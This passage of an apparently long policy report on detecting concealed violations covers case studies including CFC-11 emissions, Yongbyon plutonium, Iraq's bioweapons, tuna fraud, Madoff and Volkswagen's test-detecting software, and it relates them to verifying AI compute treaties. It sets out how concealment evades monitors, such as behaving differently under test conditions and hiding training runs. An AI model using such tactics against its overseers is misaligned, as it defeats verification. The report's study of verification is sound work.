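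The British agency gave the US Coast Guard photographs of the pipe in place and of the same spot after the pipe was gone. American inspectors boarded the ship in New York on 14 September, less than three weeks after the discharge, and some of the crew followed orders to lie to them. In December 2016 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $40 million. The court later awarded the engineer $1 million.

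Prosecutors said that the ship had been dumping through bypass equipment since 2005, a year after it entered service. The concealment period was therefore about eight years, and the confirmation lag was more than three. The American reward was available throughout, and many engineers must have worked on the ship in that time, so the prospect of money did not lead to quick exposure. The reward may not have motivated the man who finally reported the dumping either, since he went first to the British authorities, who offered no comparable reward. He could easily leave the ship at the next port, however, and the photographs preserved the evidence after the pipe was removed. By contrast, Pasechnik's debriefers had to wait more than a year to see any of the sites he described.

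### A simple model of leaks

A common argument holds that large conspiracies cannot last because somebody always talks. A simple model puts numbers on it. Suppose *n* people know a secret, and each has the same chance *p* of leaking it in any year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* stay silent for a year with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the secret survives *t* years with probability

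(1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking per year, the secret's chances of survival are:

| People who know | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | less than 0.0001% |

If everyone who knows a secret has the same yearly chance *p* of leaking it, the total risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 100 people keeping a secret for ten years is as risky as 1,000 people keeping it for one. The annual chance of detection from leaks alone is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* people, or about 10% for 100 people if *p* is about 0.1%. Short projects are much less likely to leak. If 50 people knew about a four-month AI training run that broke a reporting rule, and each had a 1% yearly chance of leaking, the developer would have about an 85% chance of finishing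 before anyone talked.

The model gives implausible results when applied to all 65,000 staff in the Soviet programme. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking per year, about 65 would have leaked in the first year. The yearly chance would have to be about one in 1.4 million per employee for the secret to have a 50% chance of lasting from March 1975 to October 1989. Soviet scientists were frightened and often patriotic, but it is hard to believe they were that reliable.

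A better explanation is that most of them had little to leak or no way to leak it. The model assigns a technician who thinks she is working on vaccines the same chance of exposing the programme as an institute director who can travel to Paris. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only 50 people both understood the programme and could meet foreigners, and that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of defecting per year. The secret would then have had a 48% chance of lasting as long as it did. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to how likely an organisation is to leak. It is more useful to estimate how many people know enough to be believed and can safely reach someone who would act.

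The assumption of independence fails too, because the same borders, police and propaganda affected everyone. Suppose 1,000 people keep a secret for ten years, with an average leak rate of one in 10,000 per person per year. If they act independently, the secret has a 37% chance of surviving. But suppose there is a 50% chance that controls are so tight that nobody can leak, and a 50% chance that they are looser and everyone's rate is two in 10,000. The average rate is unchanged, but the secret's chance of surviving rises to 57%. Adding staff also does little to make a leak more likely if none of them can get out.

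In the model, any leak also ends the secret. The Sverdlovsk informants talked within a year of the accident, but sceptics could still dispute what had happened, and the Soviet Union kept denying it.

The chance of a leak also changed over time. Pasechnik left two weeks before the Berlin Wall fell, when Soviet controls were weakening, and several more people defected from the programme in the next three years. A KGB officer reviewing Biopreparat's record in 1988 would have found no defections and could easily have concluded that the risk for 1989 was negligible.

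## Physical traces: air samples, residues and satellite images

An actor that keeps its staff quiet and its paperwork in order may still leave evidence it doesn't control, such as a gas in the atmosphere, dust on a workbench or a new building in a satellite photograph. Such a trace is useful only if the activity is hard to do without leaving it, and if it lasts long enough or travels far enough for an outsider to detect. The outsider also needs a baseline, meaning a good idea of what the air, dust or photograph would look like without the activity.

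Many violations leave no useful trace. Oily water from a ship's bypass pipe disperses within hours or days. Nitrogen oxides from a Volkswagen diesel don't last long either, so researchers had to measure them at the exhaust. A germ-weapons plant may give off nothing detectable until it has an accident, as happened at Sverdlovsk. Nuclear explosions are much harder to hide, because they produce sound waves and radioactive particles that a network of about 300 stations can detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no clear case of a state breaking a nuclear test ban.

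### CFC-11, a gas that declined too slowly

CFC-11 was once commonly used as a refrigerant and to make insulating foam expand. In the stratosphere it breaks down and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010.

CFC-11 has no natural source and survives in the atmosphere for more than 50 years on average, so winds carry it to measuring stations all over the world. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has tracked it for decades. But in 2008 old foam and appliances still held about 1.4 million tonnes of the gas, which leaks out slowly. Scientists therefore expect some emissions even if every country obeys the treaty, and can detect new production only when emissions exceed the expected leakage.

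Nobody can measure the world's emissions directly, but scientists can calculate them from the amount in the air:

emissions = amount destroyed each year − net yearly fall in the amount in the air.

Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly one part in 57.5 of the gas each year, and one part per trillion of CFC-11 in the atmosphere weighs about 23,000 tonnes. With round numbers, the calculation looks like this:

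| | 2002–2012 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration (parts per trillion) | 247 | 230 |
| Amount in the air | 5.7 million tonnes | 5.3 million tonnes |
| Destroyed each year | 99,000 tonnes | 92,000 tonnes |
| Net fall each year | 48,000 tonnes | 23,000 tonnes |
| Implied emissions each year | about 50,000 tonnes | about 69,000 tonnes |

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used models that track how air moves between regions. It estimated CFC-11 emissions at 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016. Emissions rose by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

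The decline could also have slowed without a rise in emissions if winds carried less of the gas up to the stratosphere, where it breaks down. To test this, Montzka and colleagues compared the two hemispheres. Most CFC-11 is emitted in the north, so northern air contains slightly more of it, and after 2012 the difference grew by about 50%. In simulations with constant emissions, changes in the winds did not make the difference grow, but they did account for part of the slower decline, so the true rise in emissions may have been as little as half the estimate.

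Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the source was in East Asia. In autumn, some of the air reaching the observatory carries pollution from that region. Levels of two other industrial chemicals had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

Old foam was an unlikely explanation because the share of stored CFC-11 that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years. If the gas had come from demolished buildings, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, which used most of it in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

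### Finding the source

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two stations near China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 readings there stay close to the global background when the air is clean and jump when it has crossed a region that emits the gas. The researchers used weather data to trace the air's path before each reading, then estimated the pattern of emissions that best explained the jumps.

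Four models showed that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for 40–60% of the global rise. The method could not reliably locate sources more precisely than by province. "The further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes," Rigby told Eos.

Investigators had already identified individual users of the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, began looking for them after Montzka's paper appeared in May 2018. Its undercover investigators contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online trading platforms, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, which they chose mostly because it was cheaper and worked better than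 the legal alternatives. In July, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) argued that use on the scale they described could explain most of the extra emissions. Laboratory tests later found the gas in foam samples from three of the companies. New York Times reporters also found factory owners in the town of Xingfu who admitted using it, though Live Science notes that one expert doubted the town's factories could account for the whole rise.

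The Chinese government soon confirmed part of this. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* describes a letter from one of China's embassies, which said that inspectors had uncovered two illegal producers. They had also checked 19 foam companies, found CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six. But a much larger search in August 2018 found the gas at only 10 of 1,172 companies, and in May 2019 the environment ministry still denied large-scale illegal use.

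EIA probably approached companies it already suspected, which would help explain the difference between 18 of 21 and 10 of 1,172. A salesman also has less reason to hide a cheap ingredient from a potential customer than from an inspector. Staff at a factory in Hebei told EIA that they received warnings of inspections and hid the materials.

Hu Jianxin, a Peking University scientist, had a better objection to the atmospheric estimate. He argued that 7,000 tonnes of emissions implied tens of thousands of tonnes of use, and asked who could be buying so much. Caixin assumed that a tenth of the gas escapes and arrived at 70,000 tonnes, more than China's production quota for the main legal substitute. A tenth is probably too low. By industry estimates, 4–10% of the gas escapes during its production and 17–50% during foam-making. At those rates, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require about 13,000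 to 35,000 tonnes of production, which is still a large illegal trade but more believable than 70,000 tonnes.

Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to about their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Publicity and the Chinese crackdown probably contributed to the fall, but they may not fully explain it. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, started to fall one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Illegal production may therefore have begun to decline in 2017, before Montzka and colleagues published their findings.

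If the hidden production began around 2012, it stayed hidden for five to six years. In 2016 Montzka gave talks on the uneven decline, but still treated a change in air circulation as a possible cause. Some Chinese officials knew of individual cases earlier. Caixin reports that in 2015 inspectors in Shandong found that one company had illegally made 1,102 tonnes between November 2011 and October 2012. Two years later a provincial official wrote in a trade journal that many companies there had illegally bought or used the gas. The atmospheric measurements added evidence that such cases were part of something much bigger.

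### Plutonium residues at Yongbyon

Air samples can reveal an activity thousands of kilometres away, but inspectors looking for nuclear material usually have to enter the building. Environmental sampling means collecting dust, soil, water or other material in and around a site and testing it for traces of nuclear work. Indoors, inspectors usually take a swipe, which means wiping a surface with a cloth. Even careful cleaning can leave particles behind, and a laboratory needs very few of them.

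North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material. A reactor produces plutonium inside its fuel, and a reprocessing plant then has to extract it chemically. North Korea said that in one operation in 1990 it had extracted about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods used in its small reactor at Yongbyon.

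*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the agency tested this account. Inspectors swiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. They also sampled the separated plutonium and the waste. The plant's technicians had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and North Korean officials said that some technicians received excessive radiation doses.

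The swipes allowed the laboratories to date the work. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After *t* years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is about

2^(*t*/14.3) − 1.

That comes to 5 americium atoms per 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, all the residues should have looked about two years old. The IAEA's results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

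Other measurements contradicted the declaration. The share of plutonium-240 in a fuel's plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in a reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore contain the same proportions, but the samples did not match, which suggested that the plant had also processed other fuel. The measurements also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or run at higher power, than North Korea said, and had therefore produced more plutonium.

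North Korea replied that old waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the new waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how conditions varied inside the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but it could not explain the glove-box results.

According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the inconsistencies emerged in July 1992, only about two months after inspections began. The first undeclared separation had taken place about three years earlier, in 1989. The hidden work might have been discovered much sooner if North Korea had not waited more than six years to let inspectors in.

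The IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. If it came from a small research reactor, it was probably a few tens of grams at most. If it came from the Yongbyon reactor, it could have been several kilograms, enough for a bomb. The agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, which might have settled the question, but North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. On 1 April 1993, about nine months after the first discrepancies, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. The board based its finding on the refusal of access and did not claim to know that North Korea had diverted plutonium to weapons.

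### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each side had to put any new early-warning radar on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country might help to guide defensive missiles. The treaty provided for no inspections. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that each side instead relied on its own "national technical means", a euphemism mainly for spy satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

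In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Construction seems to have started around 1980, so the radar was probably concealed for about three years. American satellites could already photograph very large areas, but an early building site in a remote forest is easy to overlook, and analysts may not have been able to identify the radar until its main buildings had taken shape.

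The Soviet Union said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed at any location. Photographs could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not directly what it was for. The Americans pointed out that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars. The Reagan administration called it "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and a definite one a year later. But no neutral body could rule on the accusation, and Soviet officials kept denying it. In 1987 they let American congressmen visit the unfinished site.

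In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The confirmation lag was therefore about six years, twice the probable concealment period. The lag would be less than two years if the American finding of early 1985 counted as official confirmation, but the United States was the accuser. The evidence in 1983 had been good enough to identify the breach, and the main change by 1989 was in Soviet politics. The long dispute did less damage than it might have, because the radar took so long to build that it never came into operation.

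### What a trace can't settle

An image often shows an object more clearly than its purpose. In the 1960s some American defence technologists argued that the Soviet Union could turn the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, into a defence against nuclear missiles. Intelligence analysts disagreed, and the argument continued until a Soviet official said in 1970 that almost every component would need replacing. After the ABM Treaty, a senior American satellite official warned that photographs would rarely expose a missile-defence system disguised as an air-defence one. Images and power readings from an AI data centre may also not show what its chips are computing.

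Traces can also fail to show who is responsible. Eastern China accounted for only about half of the rise in CFC-11, and by 2021 scientists had not located the source of the rest. Monitoring stations cover some regions poorly, so a factory there could add to the global total without producing a clear local signal. Professor Ray Weiss, who helps run one of the monitoring networks, told the University of Bristol that governments had begun to expand coverage because of the CFC-11 findings.

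Estimates of the scale of concealed activity may stay wide for decades. POGO's *Summary of North Korea's Nuclear Arsenal* lists estimates ranging from about 6 to 24 kilograms for the plutonium North Korea secretly extracted, which could be enough for one bomb or several. For CFC-11, scientists estimate that illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock held in foam. That stock leaks slowly, so emissions are also an imperfect guide to when the CFC-11 was produced.

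A poor baseline can hide an activity. Scientists had expected CFC-11 to decline 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002, as old foam ran out of gas, but the rate of decline stayed steady for a decade. They attributed the difference to their incomplete understanding of where the gas came from and how it broke down, so a few thousand tonnes of illegal production a year could have gone unnoticed. The increase in emissions after 2012 stood out because it was larger and followed a decade of steady decline.

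In September 1992, IAEA inspectors visited one of the suspected waste sites at Yongbyon and saw an ordinary one-storey building under military control. Older satellite photographs showed the building with two storeys, before workers piled earth around the lower one. They also showed trenches, possibly for pipes, running to the building from the reprocessing plant. Without those photographs, the agency would have had little reason to ask whether there was anything beneath it.

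North Korea later destroyed evidence that the IAEA needed to check the reactor's fuel history. In 1994 it began to unload the reactor's fuel, and the IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions. Measuring those rods could have shown whether they had been in the reactor since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced earlier fuel that might have been used to make plutonium. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods only after it had moved them to a storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the reactor each had come from. The IAEA refused because the results would have been meaningless.

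## Accounts that do not add up

The IAEA caught North Korea with dust and isotopes, but most of its routine work is closer to bookkeeping. A plant's operator records how much nuclear material arrives and leaves, and inspectors check whether what remains matches the books. This check is called a material balance:

unexplained quantity = opening stock + inputs − recorded outputs − closing stock.

The US Department of Energy, quoting an IAEA glossary, distinguishes items inspectors can count from bulk material they have to measure. If a store of sealed fuel rods is one rod short, something has gone wrong, even if only a clerical mistake. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, some gap between the records and the measurements is normal, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the pipes.

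Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of uranium powder, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends with 240 kg. That leaves a gap of 10 kg. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.5%, the four errors are 1, 5, 4.75 and 1.2 kg. If the errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 7 kg. A plant that had diverted nothing would therefore show a gap of 10 kg or more about 8% of the time.

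The inspectors have to decide how large a gap should trigger an investigation:

| Gap that triggers an alarm | False alarms per 1,000 honest balances | Chance of catching a theft of 21 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 7 kg | 159 | 98% |
| 14 kg | 23 | 84% |
| 21 kg | 1 | 50% |

An agency that checked 100 honest plants every month would get about 190 false alarms a year at the tightest threshold, and its staff would probably stop taking them seriously. At the loosest threshold it would get one or two a year, but a thief who took 21 kg would have an even chance of escaping notice.

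Checking accounts over a longer period helps detect a thief who takes a little at a time, because random errors partly cancel out while the thefts add up. It doesn't help distinguish steady theft from a biased scale, which adds the same false gap every month.

### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons, and a UN Special Commission checked whether it had complied. Iraq said it had never had such weapons and admitted only to a military research project that employed ten people between 1986 and 1990.

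According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the commission tried in autumn 1994 to account for the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. The Middle East Policy Council recounts that inspectors found that a purchasing office in Iraq's military industry ministry had imported 39 tonnes of it. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosing disease in hospitals.

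The commission's report of April 1995, published by the United Nations (1995), contains the figures for a balance:

| | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | unknown, treated as 0 |
| Imported by the purchasing office in 1988 | 39 |
| Hospital use, 1988–1994, at most | 1.4 |
| Still in storage under UN monitoring | 22 |
| Unexplained | 15.6 |

The commission's own figure for the missing medium was 17 tonnes, because it made no deduction for hospital use. Iraq had declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the deduction makes little difference. At that rate, the 1988 purchase alone would have supplied the hospitals for almost 200 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. The gap is too large to be plausibly explained by measurement error.

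Hospitals normally buy growth medium in packs of up to 1 kg because it spoils quickly once opened, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It also left out the types hospitals use most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. By this account, Iraq had sent none to regions without riots and had not resupplied the looted hospitals from the 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them. The commission also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which undermined the claim of a one-off mistake.

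Iraq had admitted making germ agents for an offensive programme before Hussein Kamel, whom many accounts credit with exposing the programme, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes. On 1 July, Rolf Ekeus, the commission's head, announced that Iraq had handed over secret information about its biological arsenal, including what had happened to the 17 tonnes. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported this on 30 July, about a week before Kamel left. At that point Iraq still denied putting the agents into weapons.

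That denial collapsed after Kamel defected. The government gave the commission what the United Nations (1999) later called "an extensive cache of documents". In October Ekeus reported that Iraq had filled bombs and long-range missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*. A December report by the United Nations (1995) listed Iraq's admission of a "full-scale" programme among the information obtained since August, so the July confession is easy to overlook. The balance led to that first admission, and the defection revealed how far the programme had gone. Iraq's July account was still false on the most important point, so without the defection the rest might have stayed hidden for years.

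The concealment period, counted from resolution 687 in April 1991, was about three and a half years, and the confirmation lag was about nine months. Iraq had a strong reason to answer the inspectors, because the Security Council would not consider lifting its ban on Iraqi oil exports until Ekeus was satisfied.

The inspectors never completed the balance. In 1999 they reported that they had no firm figures for either side of it, because they couldn't verify what Iraq had acquired or what it had used and destroyed. In January 2003 President Bush cited unaccounted-for biological materials as part of his case for war. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stocks and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining germ agents in 1991 or 1992. Inspectors can't tell from such a gap alone whether a state is still hiding weapons or has destroyed them without keeping proper records.

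### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna is one of the most valuable fish in the sea. Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed on national catch limits in 1985 and set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) in 1993 to manage them. The commission relied on the catches that crews recorded in their logbooks. Because Japan eats most of the world's catch, sales at Japanese wholesale markets offered a separate record of how much the boats had caught.

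*Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) describes how long the commission took to use that record. Scientists began to worry about unreported catches in the early 1990s, soon after the limits started to restrict the Japanese fleet. In December 1996 a surveillance flight spotted at least 50 boats, 40 of them Japanese, in a fishing ground that Japan had officially closed. An early analysis of the market data followed, but its authors withdrew it because of doubts about the statistics. In 2005 the Australian government, prompted by its fishing industry, presented a new analysis, and Japan agreed to an independent review.

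The figures in the review panel's 2006 report implied about 178,000 tonnes of unreported catch between 1985 and 2005. From 1990 on, the unreported catch was larger than Japan's reported catch, and in some years more than twice as large.

The panel's report is confidential, but Phillips and Begg (2009), in *Japanese market update 2009*, set out its method and applied it to later years. For the Tokyo markets in 2006 the calculation begins like this:

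| Step | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Frozen southern bluefin sold | 6,722 |
| Farmed fish (6.48% of sales) | −436 |
| Fish counted twice (6.7% of sales) | −450 |
| Imported wild fish (5% of the rest) | −292 |
| Adjustment for fresh fish | −16 |
| Japanese-caught fish sold through the markets, after rounding | 5,529 |
| Japanese-caught fish sold elsewhere (15% of the total) | +976 |
| All Japanese-caught fish | 6,505 |

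Phillips and Begg then added 300 tonnes for the port of Yaizu and scaled the total up to 8,618 tonnes, because Tokyo and Yaizu handled about 79% of wholesale trade. They converted this from the weight of cleaned fish to that of whole fish, added exports, and assigned the sales to the years the fish were caught, since traders can keep frozen tuna for two years. This gave a 2006 catch of 6,950 tonnes, compared with a reported 4,312. The gap was 2,638 tonnes, or 3,465 if fewer fish were counted twice. The original panel could not agree on the extent of double counting either, so it gave two sets of estimates.

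Japan admitted overfishing for only one year, 2005, when it reported to the CCSBT that it had caught 7,855 tonnes, 1,790 more than its allocation. It accepted a cut in its quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for five years, as The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006) reported. But it disputed the assumptions behind the market estimates. In 2008 it argued that farmed and imported fish made up much more of the sales than the panel had assumed, which would mean its own fleet had caught fewer fish.

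Phillips and Begg replied that Japan had not shared enough detail about its surveys, and that its new share for imported wild fish might exceed the imports recorded at customs. Japan had also left the off-market share at 15%. Itoh and Akiyama (2023), in *Improvement of the estimation of Japanese southern bluefin tuna catch*, found that only about 60% of Japanese-caught fish went through the markets, compared with the 85% the panel had assumed. Raising the imported share from 5% to 30% cuts the estimated catch by about 26%, but lowering the market share from 85% to 60% raises it by about 42%, so the two changes nearly cancel out. The 60% figure comes from later years, so it doesn't establish what happened in 2008, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which assumptions people update.

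Japan had a better case against using the method to check recent catches. Even after Itoh and Akiyama updated the assumptions, the method put Japan's catch for 2019–2021 more than 1,000 tonnes below what the fleet had reported. Boats have little reason to over-report catches that count against their quota, so the error was probably in the method. Clarke (2022) calculated in *Verification of All Members' Catch through Monitoring of Southern Bluefin Tuna Product* that realistic changes to the assumptions could move the result by 2,000 to 5,000 tonnes. The gaps of about 1,000 to 3,700 tonnes for 2006–2008 are therefore weak evidence of continued cheating.

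The older gap is much harder to explain without underreporting. If every Japanese-caught fish had gone through the markets, the estimates would fall by only 15%, and the fleet would still have caught at least 1.7 times what it reported after 1990. For 1984–1988, before the limits restricted the Japanese fleet, the same method gives a gap of between −3% and 7% of the reported catch. A constant bias in the method should have produced a large gap in those years too. The bias could have changed around 1989, but it would have had to change a great deal just as fishers gained a reason to underreport.

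The market data can't show which boats caught the fish, or where. Polacheck and Davies found no sign in observers' records that boats were under-reporting while they fished legally. But the official seasons took up at most 36% of the days on which Japan's registered boats could have fished, which left them plenty of time to fish illegally. They could also have recorded southern bluefin as bigeye tuna, which looks similar once frozen. The commission's scientists assumed that Japanese boats took much of the unreported catch, but they never established the share.

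If the overfishing began around 1989, it stayed concealed for about 16 years, until the Australian analysis in 2005. Japan partially admitted to it about a year later.

### Madoff's impossible options

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran an investment business in New York that was a Ponzi scheme. He paid departing investors with other investors' money and sent everyone statements of imaginary profits. He told investors he bought shares in a few dozen of America's largest companies and limited his risk with options. He said he bought puts, which pay out if a share index falls below a set level, and sold calls, which brought in cash but gave up any gains above a set level.

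Harry Markopolos managed options portfolios for a Boston investment firm that wanted to offer a product similar to Madoff's. He tried to reproduce Madoff's results, decided that they were impossible, and took his analysis to the SEC in May 2000. He sent longer versions in 2001 and 2005.

One of Markopolos's tests compared Madoff's returns with what the strategy could earn. If the market falls 5% in a month and the puts pay out only after the first 2%, the fund still loses that 2%, plus the cost of the puts, minus the income from the calls. It should therefore lose a little money in many of the months when the market falls. In his 2005 submission, Markopolos counted only seven losing months in 14 and a half years, or 4% of the months.

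Another test compared the number of options Madoff needed with the number that existed. A put on the S&P 100, the index Madoff said he used, covers 100 times the index level. With the index at about 560 in late 2005, each put protected about $56,000 of shares. Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed at least $20 billion, which would have required roughly 360,000 puts, more than all the S&P 100 puts outstanding on the exchange. Madoff said he bought his options privately from banks, but banks selling that much protection would have had to protect themselves on the same exchange.

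This test needed no access to Madoff's books, because no investor can hold more of something than exists. But it could not show what kind of fraud he was committing. Markopolos at first thought Madoff might be making real profits by illegally trading ahead of his brokerage customers. By 2005 he considered a Ponzi scheme far more likely.

The SEC's New York office declined to investigate in 2001. It opened an inquiry after the 2005 submission, but the SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that inexperienced staff had run it badly. The staff distrusted Markopolos because he was a competitor who might want a reward, and because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. They concentrated on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser, and they relied on Madoff for most of their information.

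The staff also came very close to catching him. In May 2006 Madoff testified that a central depository held his customers' shares, and he gave them his account number. The depository could have told them that the shares weren't there, but they never asked. They asked another regulator whether Madoff had held options on a particular date, and did not follow up when it said he had held none. They also drafted a letter to the European firms he claimed to trade with, but did not send it.

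Madoff confessed to his sons on 10 December 2008, after investors hit by the financial crisis asked to withdraw about $7 billion that he didn't have. Markopolos's first submission was specific enough for a competent outsider to check, so the confirmation lag, counted from then, was about eight and a half years. It is less certain how long the fraud was concealed. Madoff said it began in the early 1990s, but investigators found evidence that it started much earlier.

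### From a gap to an explanation

The UN inspectors, the tuna scientists and Markopolos all had figures that the suspect did not control. Iraq bought its medium from foreign suppliers, Tokyo's city government published the market sales, and an exchange counted the options. Madoff's own statements were no use, since he could make his invented trades match his invented profits. In 2008 reporters tested LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, in a similar way, by comparing the borrowing costs that banks reported with market prices for insuring those banks' debts.

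An independent record can become less useful as a market changes. The traders Clarke interviewed agreed that the tuna trade had changed considerably since 2006 and that many unknowns made it hard to verify catches from market data. The commission has since turned to other checks, and its secretariat now compares members' catches with catch documents and trade statistics every year, according to CCSBT's *Secretariat's Japanese Market Analyses 2025* (2025).

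A gap is also stronger evidence of concealment when few innocent uses could explain it. Hospitals were the only plausible civilian customers for Iraq's growth medium, and they needed less than a hundredth of it each year. If Iraq had had a large vaccine industry, the same 39 tonnes might not have raised suspicion. Computing is closer to the vaccine example, because a developer can use the same chips to train a model or to serve its customers.

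Somebody also has to be able to demand an answer. The UN commission could keep Iraq's oil off the market until it got one. The tuna scientists worked by consensus with the country under suspicion, and for years they could not agree on an estimate of the unreported catch to use in their models. The SEC had the clearest power of the three because it could compel Madoff and his trading partners to produce records, but its staff were so reluctant to believe Markopolos that they hardly used that power.

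## Scientists, journalists and opposition groups

Outsiders often discover concealed activity while trying to answer some other question. Harry Markopolos examined Madoff's returns because his employer wanted to sell a similar product. Regulators mostly check whether a company has passed a particular test or filed a particular form. The company knows these requirements in advance, so it can prepare for them more easily than for a question nobody has asked before.

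Officials may also have less to gain from a discovery than outsiders do. An inspector who shows that a company cheated for six years also shows that the agency accepted its figures all that time. A university team doesn't have to worry about embarrassing the regulator, although it may worry about lawsuits or losing a sponsor.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The EPA cut its limit on nitrogen oxide emissions from new cars by more than 90%, starting with the 2007 model year (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that supervisors had realised it could not design a diesel for the American market that both met the new limit and attracted enough buyers. Its engineers instead wrote software to beat the official test.

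The EPA tests cars on rollers in a laboratory. The driver follows a published sequence of speeds, which takes about half an hour in the main test, so that cars can be compared. Volkswagen's software monitored the car's speed, the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It ran the pollution controls properly when these matched the test and cut them back otherwise. Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

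The people who exposed the software hoped to show that diesels could be clean. European researchers had found that diesel cars there emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on certain roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, expected American diesels to do much better because US rules were stricter, and planned to use them as an example for European governments. In November 2012 it asked for proposals, and a team at West Virginia University won the contract, worth about $69,000 according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

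The team tested three cars between March and May 2013: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The choice was partly luck. In University of Michigan LSA's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*, John German of the ICCT recalls that the group had first picked a Mercedes, but the rental agency sold it and no other agency in California had one. The researchers had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but moved to California because they could find suitable cars there. The move let them put the two Volkswagens through the official test at the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board.

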